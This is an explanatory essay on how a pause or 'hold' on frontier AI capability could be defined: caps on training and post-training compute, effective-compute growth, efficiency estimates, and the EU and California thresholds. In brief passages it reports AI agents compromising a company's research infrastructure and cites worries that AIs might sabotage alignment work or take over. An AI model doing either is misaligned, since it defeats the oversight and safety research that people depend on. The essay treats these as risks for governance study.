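# What a Hold on Frontier AI Capability Would Freeze

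## What a capability hold is meant to keep still

A capability hold is a deliberate stop at a chosen level of frontier AI capability. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day, currently large models from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under a hold, unlike a shutdown, people keep using existing AI systems, above all for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Since 2023, researchers, company staff and campaigners have proposed many rules that would produce something like a hold, but they disagree about what should stay fixed. Some would fix the computation used in training, others a test score, and others the model itself. AI systems could keep improving under some of these rules without anyone violating them.

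### Why stop at a level

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, gives the basic argument in an essay on "capability restraint", which means slowing or stopping AI development for the sake of safety. He argues that safety work takes time because people at each stage have to learn enough to control the next, stronger generation of AI. If that generation arrives before they have learned it, they may not get a second try. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the work, though they would still need time even if they did all of it.

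Restraint is one of three "security factors" in Carlsmith's scheme. The other two are safety progress, which is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and risk evaluation, which is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.

AI labor is also the reason to stop at a particular level instead of as early as possible. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, an earlier essay in the same series, describes a "sweet spot" where AI systems are capable enough to improve the security factors radically, provided people can get that work out of them, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. A year of delay in this zone adds a year of research by a very large number of capable AI systems, while a year of delay before it adds mostly human work. If the world will tolerate only so much delay, the delay should therefore come in the sweet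 spot.

Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive. Tolerance for delay may not be fixed, since an early pause could give governments practice and make a later one easier. A plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment invites doubt about whether anyone will stop. The zone is also more dangerous than the ones before it, because systems that strong could drive rapid capability progress if someone used them for that purpose. He describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labor makes AI more capable and one in which AI labor makes stronger AI safe to use. A hold is meant to stop the first loop while the second continues.

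The sweet spot may also not exist, because systems good enough to transform alignment research might already be good enough to take over. If it does exist, it might be so narrow that development passes straight through it, or people might stop there and then fail to get useful work out of the AIs. Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines ways automation could fail. Among the concerns he takes most seriously are that humans might be unable to tell good alignment work from bad, and that AI systems might sabotage safety work while doing other work well.

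Carlsmith attributes to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group, the view that AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, which will first require enhancing human intelligence. On that view, a hold near human level comes too late. Carlsmith replies that biological enhancement would probably need more than a decade of restraint, and he doubts that an international regime could last for decades, in large part because governments would find research on algorithms so hard to police.

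Delay also does harm, so each further year of a hold has to reduce risk enough to justify it. Carlsmith assumes that the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying in any year (about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people) and that civilization runs a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects at least the first few years to meet that threshold easily. But most of the reduction would come from research done in those years, so the case for extending a hold is much weaker if it leaves AI systems idle than if it puts them to work. Carlsmith similarly argues that a regime relying on automated alignment research has to provide access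 to sufficiently capable AIs and enough computation to run them.

Proposals also differ on where to set the level. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors aggressive slowing from around "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. In the same group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the pause comes later, when AIs are roughly at the level of top human geniuses.

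Some of the labor already exists. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent's running time each) for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. OpenAI also says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 3.1 figure covers all of OpenAI's research, not only alignment, and it measures hours run, which is a poor guide to work done. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

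### The layers of an AI system

What an AI system can do depends on several layers, and a rule can fix one of them while leaving the rest free.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict text and other data, and this process sets its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A phone keyboard does a very small version of the same task when it suggests the next word.

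Post-training is all training of a model after pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Chatbots answer questions because of post-training. A model that has only been pretrained may follow a question with five more, as if it were completing a quiz sheet. Post-training can be cheap for what it yields. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that when companies turned to training models to reason, they for a time got gains comparable to those from more pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost.

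Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Someone who picks the slower "thinking" setting for a tax question uses more of it.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A coding assistant needs one to open files, run a program, read the error message and try again. A scaffold can greatly improve a model's performance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports scores on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI system can post-train a small model on a single chip within ten hours. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% without a special scaffold and 44.7% inside Locus, a system built by the company Intology. With Locus and no retraining, Opus 5 outscored another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which scored 41.8%.

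Context is the input available to a model while it works. If a user pastes a tenancy agreement into a chat, the same model can work out how much notice the tenant must give, which it could not do without the agreement.

OpenAI saw these layers interact in the summer of 2026. After discovering on July 20 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. On August 7 it put further security restrictions on one of them, Astra. Over the next week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it tracked fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. This was one week at one company, and the restriction concerned security and set no ceiling on capability, but the shift is roughly what one should expect when a rule closes off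 one use of expensive chips. The effect of a hold depends heavily on where those chips go next, because they could run alignment research or improve a layer that the rule leaves open.

### Level, amount and pace

An imaginary laboratory has one model and 100,000 chips, and cannot buy more. The model usually completes research tasks that would take a skilled person a day, but usually fails at those that would take a month. The laboratory uses 70,000 chips to serve paying customers, 25,000 for safety research and 5,000 for capabilities research, meaning work whose purpose or effect is to make frontier models more capable. (The shares follow an example from the AI Futures Project.) Of the safety chips, 10,000 run copies of the model and 15,000 run the experiments those copies design. If each chip runs one copy at the speed of a human researcher, a copy working around the clock completes three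 eight-hour workdays every day, so the laboratory gets 30,000 agent-workdays of safety research daily.

A rule could fix the level of capability, which here is the ability to do day-long tasks. It could fix the amount of AI labor, which is the number of copies multiplied by their speed and the hours they run. Or it could fix the pace by setting how long the laboratory must take to get from day-long tasks to month-long ones.

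A capability hold fixes the model's level of capability but lets the amount of work it does grow. If the laboratory's engineers find a way to run each copy on half a chip, the same 10,000 chips supply 60,000 workdays a day from a model no more capable than before. The saving can also raise the level, though, because the laboratory could use it to let each copy think for twice as long, and the model may then manage some tasks it couldn't do before. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* discusses a similar uncertainty about whether AI systems that research hardware and software efficiency would create a loop that mainly increases the number of AIs or the ability of each.

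Much of the argument in 2026 has been about pace. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project takes this to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional version, in which incentives would move resources out of automated AI research if it crosses a danger threshold, and into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth's comparison with a car, in which pausing means stepping on the brakes and pacing means not attaching a rocket engine, or at least not one that nobody can turn off. A pace rule would delay the imaginary laboratory's month-long model, while a hold would forbid the laboratory to build it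 until someone lifted the hold.

The level of AI capability matters even to people who think mainly about the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project objects to its own proposal for constant shares of computing power because most of the extra time the proposal provides comes at relatively low capability levels. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and the AIs are smart enough to help with alignment and governance.

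### Two tests and seven definitions

Two tests apply to any definition of a hold. The first is room for research labor, which is how much safety research the imaginary laboratory can get from its chips while obeying the hold, and how capable the model doing that research can be. The second is capability creep, which is a rise in what AI systems can do even though the laboratory keeps every term of the hold.

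Either test is easy to pass alone. Switching off all 100,000 chips would keep capability where it is, but it would also stop the research. Letting the laboratory do as it likes would give it all the labor it can run, but nothing would be held. Passing both is hard because the things that make copies of the model productive researchers, such as more inference compute, better scaffolds and richer context, also let capability creep up. People can accept a good deal of creep if they set the hold far below the danger point, though the researchers will then be weaker. If they set it just below that point, they can accept almost none.

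The main candidates since 2023 are these:

- A cap on training compute limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may spend on training a model.
- A cap on post-training limits the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer may apply to a model after pretraining.
- A freeze on weights lets developers run their existing models but not alter them or train stronger ones.
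- A benchmark ceiling forbids models that score above a set mark on a chosen test or index.
- A ceiling on elicited capability limits the most that a system can do when skilled testers try hard to bring it out.
- A limit on research compute restricts the computing power that a developer may spend on capabilities research, and a companion rule keeps the newest models from doing that research.
- A limit on pretraining loss forbids pretrained models that predict held-out text, meaning text kept out of their training, better than a set value.

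## Capping training compute, 2023 to 2025

The best-known early call for a stop was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It called on every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, but the letter did not define how to measure power. "More powerful" could have meant a bigger training run, a higher exam score or a wider range of skills. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so even a lab that judged power by the size of the training run had no official figure to stay under. The letter came closest to a measure when it quoted and endorsed an OpenAI statement that the most advanced efforts should at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating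 new models".

Compute became the usual measure largely because a developer can count it before a run starts. A test score arrives only once the model exists, which is late if the worry is about the model existing. To plan a run, a developer has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data, and those two numbers give the total. The rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

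where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is made up of two operations per weight and token when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training process works out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

An inspector can check that total by counting chips and days. If each of the imaginary laboratory's 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Large clusters are hard to hide, and few companies make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international regime that relies on such checks. It would include reports on data-center use, an inspection agency, and a ban on advanced chip imports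 for countries whose domestic rules the agency has not certified.

### Thresholds that cap nothing

The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold for training compute, but crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers for neglecting them.

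The American figure is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold and requires developers of models above it to publish safety information and report critical incidents.

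A developer that crosses any of these thresholds takes on duties but may keep training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A capability hold would use the same kind of threshold as a limit, so its designers would have to consider how much capability developers can get from a fixed number of operations. Regulators can mostly avoid that question when they only require reporting.

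### Effective compute

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, because developers find better algorithms and data. Researchers express this improvement as a compute-efficiency gain. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain since a chosen reference date.

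Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and the efficiency of training methods triples every year. After one year, a run at the cap does what would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods in use when the treaty began. After three years, a run that still complies with the treaty does what would have taken 10^26 × 3^3, or 2.7 × 10^27, FLOP with those original methods.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho, who co-wrote it, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and now trusts the number less. With updated data, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The study also wrongly assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given time. MIT researcher Parker Whitfill argued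 that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. Ho guesses that the rate, counting post-training, is about tenfold a year.

Other methods give different rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare old and new models, and its main method yields sixfold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got 3.5-fold a year from the length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish. The highest rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model trained with the least compute yet to reach each level of capability. Its headline rate depends on subjective weights given to each level; the median across levels, according to Ho, is 16-fold a year.

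The lowest figure comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. Researchers took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year.

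| Estimate | Gain per year | Reported range | What a 10^26 FLOP run is worth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× (one standard deviation) | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) | 2.2 × 10^28 |
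| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 10^29 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | | 2.2 × 10^31 |

The last column spans nearly five orders of magnitude, but the highest rates probably don't apply to a cap at the frontier. They measure how quickly later developers catch up with an existing level of capability, often through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho notes that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level with less compute but doesn't make higher levels reachable at the same compute. If nobody may train above 10^26 FLOP, developers at the cap have no larger model to distill from.

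Some savings in training cost also don't change the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. One tentative breakdown of that 600-fold saving is 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from better use of the hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Under a FLOP cap, the two hardware factors lower the cost of the permitted run but don't make it larger. Only the improvements in algorithms and data raise effective compute, by a combined 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

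### How much of the progress needs larger runs

These calculations all assume that a better algorithm gives the same gain at any size of run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The researchers removed its later refinements one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most refinements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, those tested cut it by less than a factor of ten, well below the product of their separate gains.

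They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced around 2017, across a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend is extended to the training budgets of 2023, the Transformer has a 352-fold advantage. A second change, a better balance between model size and data known as Chinchilla scaling, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale and almost nothing in small runs. The team could reconstruct a 3,360-fold efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. The two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale.

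Much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may have been two inventions that became more useful as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train the same modern design with more compute each year. Algorithmic efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A cap would end this kind of growth as soon as it took effect, because training runs would stop getting bigger.

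Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies the difference, using figures that seem to come from an earlier version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training budgets grew, but would have risen 155-fold if every run had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP. That lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. At the slower rate, a run at a 10^26 FLOP cap would after three years match a run of 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, a quarter of the figure in the worked example. Even that may be too high, since most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which developers can't repeat.

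The evidence for those numbers is thinner than they suggest. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also exclude post-training and do not test changes in data. Ho, who takes the scale argument seriously, points out that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment also supports the data explanation, although small models may gain more from clean data than large ones do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observes there that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of data improvements made in the past by training on one mixture after another and checking the results. This matters because a hold would supply such researchers in large numbers.

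On the other hand, if each scale of training has its own useful algorithms, a cap at the frontier leaves developers with a set that few people have had the compute to explore. Forethought concludes that this scale dependence could lower an estimate of progress at constant compute, because past progress relied on growing compute, or raise it, because past progress is then a poor guide to what remains.

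### Research without growing compute

Two papers from 2025 approach the matter through the inputs to research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI systems could go on improving algorithms while the amount of compute stayed fixed. In their model the rate of improvement is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labor, human or AI. The exponent φ captures whether ideas get harder to find, λ allows for losses when many researchers work in parallel, and θ sets the overall scale. Most of the argument depends on F, particularly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If σ is above 1, extra labor can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, labor without compute soon achieves little. A runaway improvement in algorithms would then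 require new ideas to get easier to find as old ones are used up, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using changes in each company's ratio of compute to staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The simple version of the model put σ at 2.58, which means labor substitutes easily for compute. The second version replaced raw research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. It put σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more labor achieves nothing unless experiments also increase.

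Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption itself makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Relying on either estimate would be unwise.

Even in the second version, where experiments are the bottleneck, a cap on the size of training runs does not create a shortage of experiments. If the largest permitted run stays at 10^26 FLOP while research compute triples each year, a laboratory can run 27 times as many full-size experiments after three years. Creating a shortage would require a limit on total research compute.

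The paper by Whitfill and colleagues leads to a similar distinction. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on effective compute and new algorithms come from experimental compute, so that

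growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

where γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute and r measures the returns to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast. As a check, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, though the largest models fell a little below the line.

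When the forecast uses OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

A cap on the size of training runs alone would remove only the first term in the equation. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. At that value, about half the growth would continue as long as experimental compute kept expanding, and the time horizon would double roughly every 14 months. But the model leaves out research labor. Adding human staff changes the forecasts little, while a large and growing AI workforce could change them a lot. The paper also explicitly rules out runaway improvement driven by software alone.

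AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does include AI labor. In an informal run in 2026, one of its developers stopped growth in both training and experiment compute at the start of 2027. This delayed the Automated Coder stage from 2030 to 2039 and lengthened the step from there to superintelligence from 1.33 years to well over five. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 had a much smaller effect, with Automated Coder arriving in March 2031 and superintelligence about four years later. The later stop leaves more chips in place, and research already under way takes time to slow. These dates are sensitive to the model's assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the 33-parameter model because changing just one parameter can move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

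Simulations that begin after AI systems have taken over AI research give more alarming results. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute constant and still gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress fit into one year or less. It counts a roughly tenfold rise in effective compute as a year of progress, so within a year, a training run capped at 10^26 could have an effective compute of 10^29. The estimate depends on the ranges the researchers chose for uncertain inputs, and Ho argues that existing models of this kind fail to account for how much past software gains relied on larger training runs. He considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he once did but does not rule it out.

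### Low caps and high caps

A low cap leaves a margin for efficiency gains. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Under that cap, developers would need a hundredfold efficiency gain to match what a 10^26 FLOP run can do today. That would take about four years if efficiency triples each year, two if it grows tenfold each year, and seven if it doubles every 13 months. A cap set at the present frontier leaves no such margin, so any efficiency gain would carry capability past the level at which people chose to stop.

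Low caps also make some discoveries harder. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that offered little when researchers first tried it on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew. In the paper's tests on a small version of GPT-2, three techniques that do work at small scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the Transformer at large scale. Forethought therefore argues that a hard cap would hold better than earlier estimates implied, with less need to police research on algorithms. The same reasoning counts against letting runs grow while trying to slow algorithms, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. In that plan, the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035.

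Leaving this margin makes the cap harder to enforce. With chips like the imaginary laboratory's, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 30,000 chips for about three months. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 300 chips for the same time, and many more organizations have that many. Efficient developers can also train strong models under a low cap. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten times as much.

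Distillation weakens a low cap further if stronger models remain in use. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Banning the stronger models would prevent distillation from them, but it would also remove the models best able to do research during the hold.

### What the laboratory can still do

A training cap does not limit inference, so it leaves a lot of room for research labor. After its 29-day run at the cap, the imaginary laboratory can use all 100,000 chips to serve customers, run experiments and operate copies of the model. It can also buy more chips, although a growing stock adds to the overhang. The copies may get cheaper to run as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given quality about threefold a year. At that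 rate, the 10,000 safety chips that supply 30,000 agent-workdays a day would supply 810,000 after three years. However, the same essay attributes most of the fall in cost to distillation from ever-better frontier models, and a cap would slow the arrival of better models to distill from.

The cap's main weakness is that capability can keep rising under it. Even at the lowest rate in the table, a run at the cap after three years is as effective as a run with nearly four times the compute at the start. The laboratory can speed this up by having extra copies of its model work on algorithms and data, which the cap permits. It can also improve the model after pretraining, where a modest number of additional operations may bring a large gain.

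## Capping the training that follows pretraining, 2023 to 2025

A cap on pretraining needs to be paired with a limit on post-training. The post-training limit is harder to choose, because the same small number of operations can make a model much more capable or hardly change it.

### What a little more training can buy

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, apply a technique to it and record the score on some test. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the technique, assuming that developers spend the compute as well as possible in both cases. The measure is

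compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance on that test as much as five times the training compute would have. It resembles the efficiency gain behind effective compute, but it applies to only one technique and one test.

The team used published results instead of running experiments. It looked for cases in which a small model with the technique beat a large model without it, which gives a lower bound on the technique's gain. For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its pretraining took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the training in tool use added about 10^19. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on tests of facts, math and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than 20 times the pretraining compute, for about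 0.1% more compute. Toolformer gained nothing on translation, although it could call a translator.

Where no such pair existed, the team sometimes used a trend line. In one experiment, people marked every step of a model's math solutions. A checking model trained on those marks picked better answers than one trained only on whether the final answer was right, raising the score by 8 points. A larger model with about 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

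Some techniques in the survey, such as better prompts and scaffolds, leave the weights alone. These are the main ones that involve further training:

| Further training | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, math and dates; none on translation | 0.1% |
| Browsing the web, learned from human demonstrations (WebGPT) | over 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% |
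| A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | over 26 on a math test | 0.05% |
| Carefully cleaned math and science text (Minerva) | over 67 on hard math tests; about 5 on other science tests | 10% |
| Coding puzzles that the model writes and a program checks | over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| Following instructions, learned from human examples and ratings (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on instruction-following; over 130 on a few other tests; none on many | 0.3% |

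The highest figures are the least reliable. A huge gain can mean that extra pretraining does little for that test. Davidson and colleagues used a trend line to estimate a gain of 1.2 million on one math test for Minerva combined with a vote among many answers, and they took such results as a sign that the trend line was wrong. The 3,900 for InstructGPT is based on how much human raters liked its answers, which is what its training optimized. Orca's method is a form of distillation, so it cannot raise the frontier. Many of the gains are also limited to particular tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to help with everything.

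Even if several entries are ten times too high, the gains still far exceed the costs. The survey concluded that governments could watch every large training run and still miss these improvements, which many more organizations can afford. It recommended a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the capability level that people consider dangerous.

### Reinforcement learning becomes a main source of progress

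The techniques of 2023 mostly added a short stage of training after pretraining. With o1, released in 2024, OpenAI made reinforcement learning on checkable tasks a major stage of training. The developer collects tasks that a program can grade, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests. The model attempts each task many times, writing out its reasoning before it answers, and receives a reward when the program marks the answer correct. Because nobody has to write example solutions, the developer can repeat this millions of times, and the model can learn habits that no demonstration contained. The self-written coding puzzles in the table were an early, small version of this method.

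According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining. After that, companies increased pretraining little. GPT-4.5 used about ten times more than GPT-4, but OpenAI soon retired it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. A cap on pretraining would have stopped almost none of those gains. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has fixed the problems that were holding up its pretraining, so the balance may since have shifted back somewhat toward pretraining.

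Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, but DeepSeek's R1 allows a rough estimate for 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. V3 itself took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb, and MIRI's treaty paper puts R1's total at about 4 × 10^24, which would make post-training around a sixth of the whole. For 2026, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the underlying model. Digital Applied, a marketing blog, concludes that the same now holds at frontier laboratories generally, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

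Measuring reinforcement learning's share of training in FLOP also understates how much of a company's hardware it uses. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where they spend much of their time generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations in a day of reinforcement learning as in a day of pretraining. A FLOP cap would therefore permit about twice as many chip-days of reinforcement learning as of pretraining.

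Reinforcement learning is inefficient in another way, which leaves room for improvement: a long attempt may be marked only right or wrong, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, though data are scarce. If so, a fixed limit on post-training compute would allow more capability each year, just as a fixed limit on pretraining does.

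### How existing rules count later training

Under the EU's AI Act, the computation a provider uses to develop its own model further after pretraining counts toward the same total as pretraining. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to track that total throughout the model's life, in case it passes 10^25 FLOP. Providers must include computation used to generate private training data, even data they discard. A provider that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. It may exclude safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which it distills. Because of the last exemption, a hold based on this total would still allow distillation from stronger existing models.

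A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, and the original is in the class with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which its *General FAQ* presents as an advantage because most developers can build on existing models without extra paperwork.

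The one-third rule determines who has to fill in the documents, and it may do that well. But it would barely limit capability, because every kind of training in the table above uses less than a third as much compute as pretraining, and most use less than one three-hundredth as much.

California's SB 53 has no such allowance. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would cross the threshold after slightly more than 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

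If legislators turned that threshold into a ceiling, developers could split the budget between the two stages and would presumably favor whichever gave more capability per operation. Because the total never resets, a developer that had used up a model's budget could not train that model again, even to repair a fault.

### MIRI's separate limit

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs at 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that predates the treaty would count as post-training. MIRI estimates that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but MIRI thinks they can prevent large modifications.

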